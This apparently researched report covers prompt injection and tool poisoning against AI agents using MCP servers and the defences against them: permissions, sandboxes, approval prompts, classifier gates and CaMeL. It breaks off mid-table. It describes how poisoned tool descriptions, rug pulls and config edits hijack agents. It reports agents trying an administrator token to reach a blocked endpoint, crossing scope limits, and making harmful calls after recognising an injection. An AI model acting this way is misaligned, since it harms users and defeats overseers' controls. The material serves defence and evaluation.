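The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier said there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year later, he titled a blog post *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

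Without safeguards, 31.5% of the browser attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, and 3.7% of the same attacks succeeded against Opus 5.

But zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. More importantly, Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on later models, so the test doesn't measure resistance to attacks designed for Opus 5 or the safeguards around it.

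Results on the Gray Swan benchmark can go out of date within months. Between July and September, the attack success rate against Opus 5 at fifteen attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, although the model had not changed. In the September runs, filters could pass some requests to Opus 4.8, which may have contributed a little, but Anthropic found no sign that this made the other models it checked less robust on the benchmark. Most of the rise therefore probably comes from the nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The stronger version of Shade had a far larger effect on the coding results.

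Prompt injection can fairly be called nearly solved for known attacks on a well-protected browser agent, but not for attackers who can practice on a close copy of the target. A shop with a small refund agent may never attract an attacker who prepares this way, while a company whose agent can move large sums should expect one. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

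Low rates also protect less when an attack is easy to send to many targets. Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 shops whose agents each have Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07%. If the outcomes were independent, the attacker would have about a 50% chance of hijacking at least one agent. In practice, the outcomes would be correlated because the same text would reach many similar agents. A poor attack would probably fail at every shop, while a good one could succeed at hundreds at once.

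## What if the tool or its description cannot be trusted?

In the attacks described so far, the shop could trust its tools, but an outsider planted text in what they returned. An attacker can also supply the tool. Suppose the shop connects its agent to a courier's MCP server to track parcels. The server's author controls both the tool description that the model reads and the code that handles the model's calls. That code often holds a key to the shop's courier account. If the server runs on the courier's machines, the author can change the description or the code without asking the shop.

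### Instructions in the description

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that instructions hidden in a tool's description could make two popular applications, Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor, leak a user's data (Shaikh and Montaruli, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026). The company called this tool poisoning.

A poisoned tool can cause harm without being called. The description of the courier's `track_parcel` tool could contain a rule about `send_email`, and a model that followed the rule would send customers' emails to the wrong address. The trace would contain only a call to `send_email`, which the shop trusts. Invariant Labs used the term "shadowing" for attacks in which one server interferes with another server's tools.

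Asking the user before every call doesn't fully solve this, because the host loads the descriptions as soon as it connects to the server. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, adds that a developer working in an unfamiliar programming language probably won't notice a harmful addition to a command that looks legitimate.

A server can also turn malicious after someone has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. In another demonstration from April 2025, Invariant Labs built a server that first offered a harmless tool and later replaced its description with a poisoned one. The new description caused the agent to leak the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp server.

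### Malicious packages and ordinary bugs

Those were demonstrations, but in September 2025 Koi Security found a malicious server that people were using. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the Postmark service, though Postmark had not published it. The first 15 versions worked normally, but the next secretly copied every email to an outside address. The change was in the code, so reading the tool's description would not have revealed it.

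Servers built without malicious intent can still have ordinary software flaws. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe one in *VIPER-MCP*. It affected bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a computer. Bytebot's file-writing tool inserted the file path into a system command without checking it, so a specially written path could run other commands with administrator rights inside the agent's container. The model writes the path, so anyone who can influence the model might be able to exploit the flaw.

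Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 public repositories of MCP servers and found 106 previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 376 repositories. They confirmed each one by getting an agent to trigger it. The true number is probably higher, because they looked for only three kinds of flaw, and only in servers written in JavaScript, TypeScript or Python.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers running on the public internet in July 2026 and found 68 flaws worth reporting across 414 servers. Of these servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting access, but some used fixed tokens or keys instead, so not all were open to anyone. The one scan that counted servers whose tools needed no credentials at all found 106 out of 464, or 23%.

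Padilla also flagged 47 of the 414 servers under tool poisoning. That category includes tool lists that changed without notice, so the figure is not a count of malicious servers. 193 of 464 servers stopped responding between two scans three days apart, so a review of such servers can quickly go out of date.

The software that connects to servers has flaws too. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 24 confirmed entries from the public register of software flaws, most of them rated high or critical, and found problems in servers, clients and the development kits for building both.

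Some attacks add a hostile server to the user's application. Many applications list their MCP servers in a configuration file, along with the command that starts each local server. If planted text gets a coding agent to edit that file, the application may start the attacker's program. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports a flaw of this kind in the code editor Windsurf that required no action from the user. Coding agents also read instruction files from the project folder, which is risky when a stranger wrote the project. In October 2026, Forever Security reported on planted instruction files that register a hostile server.

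### Are stronger models easier to fool?

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. It used 353 tools from 45 real servers and added one poisoned tool in each of 1,348 test cases. An attack succeeded if the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that did what the attacker wanted. The researchers recorded the calls but did not check whether they would have caused harm.

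Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, with the highest rate, 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. The most successful type of attack, which worked 46.7% of the time, kept the call the user had requested but changed one of its arguments, such as the recipient of an email.

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible because they follow instructions better. Their results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models support only part of this:

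| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Turning reasoning on raised the rate by 22 to 35 percentage points for every model. Model size had no consistent effect, since the 14B model did better than the 8B and the largest did better than the 32B.

These models are now old. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups. Eleven set-ups used frameworks (software libraries for building agents), and one called the models directly. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the tools run and set up a server to receive any stolen data. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded. The table shows some of the models.

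| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 129 of 530 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 of 529 | 44.0% |
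| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted these attacks far better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Mistral's newer large model did much worse than its predecessor. As with instructions hidden in ordinary content, how a company trains its models probably matters more than how capable they are. Recognizing an attack didn't always prevent it, since in 4 of its 10 failures Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it was looking at a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

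The two tests can't be compared, so the fall from 36.5% to 22.9% isn't evidence of progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.9% in the first test and 3.6% in the second, but Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model completes its task without an attack, so R1 may simply have been bad at using these tools. The same doubt applies to any low score in the table, though less to Claude Opus 4.8's, because it explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description.

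The researchers verified that the planted secret reached their server in 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. This understates the danger, because about half of the successes were calls to fake tools on the malicious server. Those tools recorded the call but sent nothing on, whereas a real attacker's tool would have sent the data.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studies tools that web pages offer to agents. It compared model generations within a single test, which is a fairer way to look for progress. Attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description worked 0 to 18 percentage points less often on a newer group of models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, than on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But attacks that only needed the attacker's tool to be present still worked against the newer models 94% to 100% of the time.

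### Longer tasks on real servers

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 245 tasks, each containing one attack. The tasks take several steps and can involve several servers. In one task, a user asks about holdings in Johnson & Johnson, but a poisoned tool definition changes the stock symbol to Tesla's, so the agent plans correctly but looks up the wrong company.

Attack success ranged from 29.8% for Qwen3-235B to 48.2% for o4-mini. Attacks also tended to succeed more often against models that completed more tasks, with a correlation of −0.57 between task success and resistance. This is weak evidence for a trade-off between usefulness and safety, because the test covered only 13 models and the best completed just 21% of the tasks. When a model loses track partway through a task, the attack fails along with the user's request, which can make the model look more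 resistant than it is.

The overall rates also combine very different attacks. Attacks on the host succeeded 82% of the time, and one of them, which forges identity information, worked on every model. But an attacker who already controls the host doesn't need to fool the model, so these results are weak evidence of the model's judgment. Poisoned descriptions that redirected a call to a different tool succeeded 71% of the time, and the other poisoned descriptions averaged 19%.

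Adding a safety warning to the user's request lowered the overall attack success rate only from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The warning cut the success rate of some attacks, including credential theft, by more than 20 percentage points, but raised it for others, such as those that use a tool with a name similar to a trusted one. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but a developer could repeat the comparison with a current model.

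### Who should check the descriptions?

Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of the 11 frameworks and found that none checks a tool's description before passing it to the model. In nine of the 12 set-ups, attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time.

Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. This stopped 250 attacks before they reached the model. Without those cases, its rate would be 25%, about the same as the others. AG2's rate was only 4.6%. Its model still wrote the harmful calls, but the framework rarely completed them. Neither framework's behavior was designed to block poisoned descriptions.

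The researchers sent five reports of the problem to four organizations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that the host should review tool calls. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on information exactly as it receives it. Microsoft and deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, said that their software treats MCP servers as trusted, though deepset agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

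Each answer is reasonable for its component, since a library that silently edited descriptions would cause other problems. But a developer who connects a stranger's server through one of these frameworks gets no check unless they add one.

### The dispute over MCP's design

A louder argument began in April 2026 about how MCP starts local servers. The host reads a command from its configuration, and the development kit has the operating system run it. The host and server then exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio). OX Security objected that the kit runs any command it gets, even one that doesn't start an MCP server. If a product lets outsiders influence the configuration, for example through a web form, they can run commands on its machine.

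OX called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP and said up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. In its May research note *MCP Security Crisis*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also blamed "systemic design flaws".

According to OX, Anthropic called the behavior "expected", declined to change the protocol, and said developers are responsible for checking their inputs. The maintainers take the same position. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server can run any code once someone starts it, and that the stdio connection is "not a sandbox". Notes from a March 2026 maintainers' meeting, quoted by the security company Cantina, equate stdio with "arbitrary local binary execution".

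ARMO, another security vendor, accepted OX's technical findings but disputed the framing. It argued that code editors and package managers have long run commands from configuration files without this being treated as a crisis.

The maintainers are right that checking the command can't make a hostile server safe, because the server is a program the user has chosen to run. One of OX's proposed fixes is a list of permitted commands, but OX got around such a list in the product Upsonic.

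OX has good evidence that the current division of labor works badly. It listed ten products in which outsiders could run commands, and only three had a patch at the time. When that many developers make a similar mistake with the same kit, a safer default would probably prevent some of the damage, even if a determined attacker could get past it. The figure of 200,000 is much weaker evidence, because a server that uses stdio is exposed only if an outsider can reach its configuration.

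### What the specification requires

According to Cantina, the protocol now requires an application that offers to install a local server to show the user the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get explicit approval. This would help against a configuration that changes without the user's knowledge, but less against a package like postmark-mcp, whose start command looked normal.

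Under the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification, hosts should treat descriptions of a tool's behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A host can do this for the `readOnlyHint` label by ignoring it when deciding whether to ask the user. The rule is harder to apply to the main description, because the model needs that text to use the tool. The host would have to leave the tool out, show the text to a person first, or rely on the model to resist any malicious instructions in it.

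The current revision of the Model Context Protocol, from July 2026, still only recommends keeping a human in the loop for tool calls. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections, so a reviewer and a customer should see the same list. This could help reviewers check tools, although a malicious server could ignore the rule.

### Registries, signatures and fixed versions

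Developers usually find servers in online directories called registries, and a listing can look like an endorsement. OX submitted a harmless test server that imitated a malicious one to 11 registries, and nine accepted it. OX still recommends installing only from verified registries, such as GitHub's. In user studies cited by *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), many people had trouble identifying malicious servers themselves.

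An automatic scan can catch some poisoned descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for suspicious instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%), mostly because they mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason. Suppose a registry has 1,000 descriptions, 5 of them poisoned. At these rates, the scanner would flag about 72 harmless descriptions and 2 poisoned ones. A person could review those 74, but the registry could not call the other 926 safe, because about 3 of them would be poisoned.

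A valid digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key published this version and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the code is harmless. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version just like the 15 before it. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, OX proposed that marketplaces require signed manifests from developers with a verified identity, which would make it harder to impersonate another developer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no common system for signing yet, but the project's security group lists server identity and signed statements among the topics it is working on.

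Pinning the server to a specific version would have helped with postmark-mcp, because a team that had pinned an earlier, harmless version would have kept it until somebody chose to update. But pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to follow the server's releases and read the changes.

The host can pin descriptions in a similar way. When the user approves a tool, the host stores a short fingerprint computed from the text of the tool's description and schema. On each later connection, it recomputes the fingerprint and, if it has changed, blocks the tool until the user has seen the new text. This needs no language model and takes almost no time, but none of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined does it.

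The shop should add this check to its own runtime, which it could do in an afternoon. But if the courier runs the server on its own machines, the shop has no package version to pin. The courier, or someone who has broken into its systems, could change the code without changing the description, and the fingerprints would still match.

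## How much do permissions, sandboxes and human approval limit the harm?

Permissions, sandboxes and approval steps act on a call after the model has written it, so they can work even when nobody knows why the model went wrong. For example, if the shop's agent writes a call that refunds €1,850 for a mug, it may have misread the price, followed an instruction in a delivery note, or followed a poisoned tool description. A payment service that blocks refunds above what the customer paid stops the call in all three cases. Approval is the least dependable of these controls, because a person or a second model still has to make the right decision each time.

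### Least privilege in the refund agent

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The shop's developer could give the agent a read-only database account and have the payment service cap each refund at what the customer paid. The agent's credentials could cover a single customer and expire after 15 minutes. The developer could also remove the `to` field from `send_email`, so that the runtime always fills in the address on file.

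| Restriction | No longer possible | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to orders | deleting or altering orders | reading a stranger's order |
| Refund ceiling | €1,850 for a mug | €60.50, the price of the whole order, for a mug |
| Credentials for one customer | reading or refunding a stranger's order | a wrong refund on this customer's own order |
| Email only to the address on file | sending data to an outsider | a false or confusing message to the customer |

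If the agent's credentials covered only one customer, a mistyped order number would return an error instead of another customer's order. Such credentials work less well when an employee asks the agent to go through the day's open orders, which belong to many customers. But the runtime could start the model with a fresh context for each order and give it a credential for that order alone. An attacker who hid instructions in a delivery note could then get at most a refund on their own order.

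A ceiling on each refund doesn't limit the total. If a hijacked agent refunded 300 open orders at €60 each, the shop would lose €18,000 even though no single refund exceeded the ceiling. A daily limit of €2,500 on automatic refunds would prevent most of that loss. With 2,000 refunds a month averaging €25, the shop would normally pay out about €1,700 a day and rarely reach the limit.

These limits are weaker if the agent can bypass the software that enforces them. If the runtime checks a spending ceiling, and the agent also has a shell on the same machine, a shell command could reach the payment service directly and skip the check. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which compared written rules with an enforced gate, describes how a coding agent running a DeepSeek model tried to reach an address that purges calendar data. The agent tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's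 token from a backup file, and the gate blocked it seven times. A limit that relied on the agent having only a credential with few privileges might well have failed. Such attempts were uncommon, though. With neutral instructions and no gate, the agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

Secrets left within an agent's reach are a more general problem. In a small experiment by Goel, GPT-5.1 accessed secrets stored in its environment in all ten runs of one scenario. Instead of having a powerful login of its own, a company assistant can use on-behalf-of tokens, which give it no more access than the employee making the request. Goel notes that this requires extra infrastructure and can make some workflows awkward.

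### Whose token, and for which server?

MCP uses OAuth to control access to remote servers. According to WorkOS (2026), a vendor's guide to MCP's July 2026 revision, a separate authorization server interacts with the user and issues access tokens.

Suppose an employee connects the shop's agent to the courier's MCP server. The client sends her to the authorization server and names the courier's server as the one it wants to use. Once she logs in and agrees, the client receives a token for that server and attaches it to later requests. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the courier's server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. Authorization servers should also issue short-lived tokens, so that a stolen one soon stops working.

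Suppose the courier's server books returns through a separate warehouse service. The protocol forbids the courier's server from forwarding the employee's token and requires it to get its own from the warehouse's authorization server. Forwarding would work only if the warehouse accepted tokens issued for other services. Any server that had received the employee's token could then use it at the warehouse in her name, and a break-in at one server would expose every service that accepted the token. The warehouse's logs might show only the employee, which would make the misuse hard to trace.

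These rules leave two large gaps. First, authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and under the November 2025 revision, servers that run on the user's own machine should take their credentials from the environment instead. Second, a token shows only that a client may call a server, and a hijacked agent's calls carry the same valid token as its normal ones.

### What a sandbox keeps out

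A sandbox limits what an agent's programs can reach, whatever commands the model writes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, describes Claude Code's optional sandbox, which isolates shell commands from the network and most of the file system. Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and to its subfolders.

File isolation would contain an accident like the deletion of 48,000 files, provided the sandbox resolved folder links correctly. Network isolation makes it harder for a hijacked agent to send out data it has read. Both are necessary because an agent with an open network can leak any file it can read, and an agent that can write anywhere could change a program that later runs outside the sandbox.

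Sandboxes can also reduce interruptions, because users don't have to approve commands that can't do much damage. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. It didn't report how much harm sandboxing prevented.

A sandbox can't stop a harmful action that goes through a service it allows. In PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork, the sandbox blocked most outside addresses but allowed Anthropic's own interface, so the attack could send stolen files through it to the attacker's account. A sandbox would also let a false refund through, because the refund agent has to reach the payment service to do its job.

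Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability has to be configured and some tasks need the network or the host machine. Configuration mistakes can be serious, as they were when the cybersecurity tests accidentally reached real companies.

### People who click "approve"

An approval prompt shows the user a call the model has written and lets them allow or refuse it before the runtime executes it. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine.

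Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue therefore explains only part of the problem, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

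The testers had no code of their own at stake, so the owner of a live database might be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with an automated check. Even so, the prompts are a poor safeguard, because users who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would still miss more than half of them.

Users may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of this gap is probably because a plan gives users more to disagree with, rather than because they pay more attention.

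The shop could require staff approval only for refunds above €200. If 5% of its 2,000 monthly refunds were that large, staff would get three or four approval requests a day. Each request should show the order total and the customer's message from the shop's own records, because a hijacked model could write a reassuring summary.

### Letting a classifier approve

Several coding agents now let a second model decide whether to approve actions. Anthropic calls its version auto mode. By November 2026, it was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

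In the design that Anthropic first published, tools that only read and edits to files inside the project went ahead without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions went to a classifier. Its fast first stage gave a yes or no and leaned toward blocking, and a second stage reasoned about whatever the first had flagged. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations, so planted text couldn't reach it directly and the agent's explanations couldn't sway it. However, it also couldn't determine where a value came from. If a call cancelled job 123 and the user had never mentioned that number, the classifier couldn't tell whether the agent had looked it up or made it up.

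Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of calls:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching calls missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose 20 of an agent's 10,000 calls overreach. At these rates, the classifier would block about 17 of them and miss 3, and it would also block about 40 harmless calls. Those mistaken blocks are a minor problem because a blocked agent usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

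In the later experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers let through and missed 6 that they stopped.

Independent tests on less obvious cases had much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks that deliberately left some limit unclear, such as which files it could delete. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that 36.8% of actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command for a clean-up job was missing, agents often edited the underlying files instead, with the same effect. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the actions that went too far and did reach it.

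In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. They then had each product's checker judge the recorded actions again, with and without a sentence stating the missing limits, such as "only files owned by Alex".

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked | Approved, limits stated | Blocked, limits stated |
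|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 42% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 29% | 20% | 2% |

The high error rates in the first two columns are mostly due to missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results, so no checker could have identified the violation. A checker could still have blocked these actions for lack of clear authorization, which is how Anthropic says its classifier should treat vague requests. Stronger models didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 only because the model refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

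The last two columns are a best case, because the limits came from the answer key. Even then, some misses were avoidable. In one run, Codex's checker rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but approved 16 of those 76, mostly on the grounds that they were small or reversible.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the limits stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. Without them, 13 to 54 of the tasks had ended with an out-of-scope change, depending on the product.

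The 89% and the much lower figures from independent tests are compatible because they concern different mistakes. A classifier is good at detecting commands that look dangerous but poor at detecting ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. The refund agent's most likely mistakes are of the second kind, such as refunding €18.50 to the wrong order. A credential that covers only the right customer would stop that refund without a classifier having to detect the mistake.

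Evidence on deliberate attacks is also mixed. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even with auto mode and other safeguards off, so the test shows little about how much the classifier helps. The difference was larger in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, though the two modes may differ in more than the review. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code's users but wanted more independent confirmation.

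### The rule of two

Meta published a simple guide in October 2025 to when an agent needs supervision, called the "Agents Rule of Two". It considers whether, within one session, an agent

- processes input that an outsider could have written,
- has access to sensitive systems or private data, and
- can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have any two of these properties without supervision. If it needs all three, its actions require human approval or another reliable check. Unlike Willison's lethal trifecta, the rule also covers changes such as a false refund.

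The refund agent has all three. The shop could split the work between two agents. One would read complaints and orders but could only draft a recommendation. The other would issue refunds from a form with an order number and a fixed list of reasons, without reading any customer's free text. The customer or an employee would have to fill in the form, because if the first agent did, an attacker's text could still influence the refund.

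The rule concerns attacks, so an agent that satisfies it can still do great damage by mistake. For instance, a coding agent that reads only its company's own files could delete the live database. The rule also relies on human approval for the hardest cases. The experiment with paid testers suggests that approval is a weak safeguard unless the approver sees few requests and has time to read them.

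### Advice and obligations

OWASP's advice on excessive agency closely fits the refund agent. It recommends giving an agent few, narrow tools and minimal permissions, limiting its access to the user's own rights, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. It also recommends that the receiving system, such as the payment service, decide whether an action is allowed.

The UK's NCSC and its partners in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are more cautious. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice would rule out an agent that pays out money and reads customers' addresses, even with the restrictions above. The agencies also warn against checking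 permissions only when an agent starts, because an approval can go out of date while the agent is running. They want agents to be unable to change their own privileges or write to their own logs.

Most of the work on agents at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still in progress. Its cybersecurity center issued a concept paper on the identity and authorization of agents, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Booth (2026) continued with a series of posts for NIST in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against agents and how to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December.

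*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is further along but is for a different audience, mainly organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. NIST's AI center, formerly CAISI and now apparently CAISSI, wrote it with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It covers technical controls and what to do after an agent breaks out of its limits, including shutting it down, checking the containment before restarting, and notifying the government.

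All of these documents are voluntary. The word "must" in the MCP specification binds only developers who want to conform to it. The General Data Protection Regulation legally requires a shop that serves customers in the European Union to protect their data with security appropriate to the risk, but it doesn't specify which permissions an agent may have.

### When people widen the access again

Restrictions make an agent less useful. For example, an agent that can email only the address on file can't send a customer's receipt to her accountant. A developer might solve this by letting the model fill in the `to` field again, but that would also bring back the risk of leaks. The usual objection to strict limits is that people under pressure remove them, and end up with less protection than a moderate limit would have given.

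Claude Code usage is good evidence that people often bypass approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. The software company Gusto said it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely.

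There is some evidence that less intrusive checks work better. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Teams that use auto mode also ship about 25% more code changes. Users chose their own mode, so different habits or tasks could explain part of both differences. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

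The objection applies mostly to limits that interrupt honest work. Nobody has a reason to remove a refund ceiling that legitimate refunds never reach. For limits that do interrupt honest work, the shop could log each refusal and look for frequent requests. If many customers want receipts sent to an accountant, the shop could let them add a second address to their account after logging in, and the model still couldn't choose where the email goes.

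## Can software outside the model stop a hijacked call?

A refund limit applies equally to legitimate and hijacked calls, so an attacker can still issue any refund within the limit. To stop hijacked calls in particular, developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions, screen text before the model reads it, or have separate software check each call against rules.

### Why training and screening give no guarantee

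StruQ fine-tunes a model on inputs that separate instructions from data, while SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that follow the user over answers that follow planted text. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested both with Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo. The attack success rate fell from 15.5% to 3.4% with StruQ and 1.5% with SecAlign, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 59.8% to 50.2% and 48.1% respectively. On AgentLAB, where attacks build up over many steps, about half of the attacks still succeeded.

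Detectors can reduce an agent's utility even more. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, put a detector called PIGuard in front of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without any defence, fewer than 10% of the fixed attacks worked. PIGuard stopped all of them, but the agent's utility dropped from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the attacks adapted to the detector, 8.2% succeeded.

This fits the earlier finding by Nasr and colleagues that attacks tuned to a published defence usually beat it. The output of a trained model or a detector depends on the wording of the attacker's text. Nobody can test every wording, so a zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks shows only that those attacks fail. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the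 other 1%.

A rule can do better if its result doesn't depend on the attacker's wording. For example, if the runtime allows refunds only on orders that an employee has named, no text in a customer's complaint can change which orders qualify.

Such a guarantee holds only if the request is honest, every call passes through the checking software, the rules match what the owner wants, and the software applies them correctly. The shop can't count on the first condition in its customer chat, where the user is a customer who may be lying. These systems protect users from third parties, so they better suit an employee who works through complaints from strangers.

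### A refund and an email under CaMeL

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. Suppose the shop adds a tool, `get_complaint`, and an employee asks the agent to refund the mug in order A-1042 and send a copy of the order to the address in the complaint. An outsider who knows the order number wrote the complaint, gave their own address, and included hidden instructions to refund ten other orders.

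A planning model receives only the employee's request and the tool descriptions. From these it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
order = get_order("A-1042")
complaint = get_complaint("A-1042")
address = ask_reader("Find the sender's email address.", complaint)
issue_refund("A-1042", order.price["mug"])
send_email(address, order.summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. `ask_reader` passes the complaint to a second model, never to the planning model. This second model has no tools and can only return an email address. The hidden instructions may cause it to return the wrong address, but they can't add a second refund, because the program contains only one.

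They can still change a value, and the attacker doesn't need to confuse anyone, since the outsider's address really is in the complaint. The CaMeL researchers pointed out this gap in the two-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, and addressed it by having the interpreter attach labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label: the sources a value came from and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their sources, so `address` carries the complaint as its source.

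Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call's arguments and their labels. The shop's policies might work like this:

| Call | Condition | Labels in this run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
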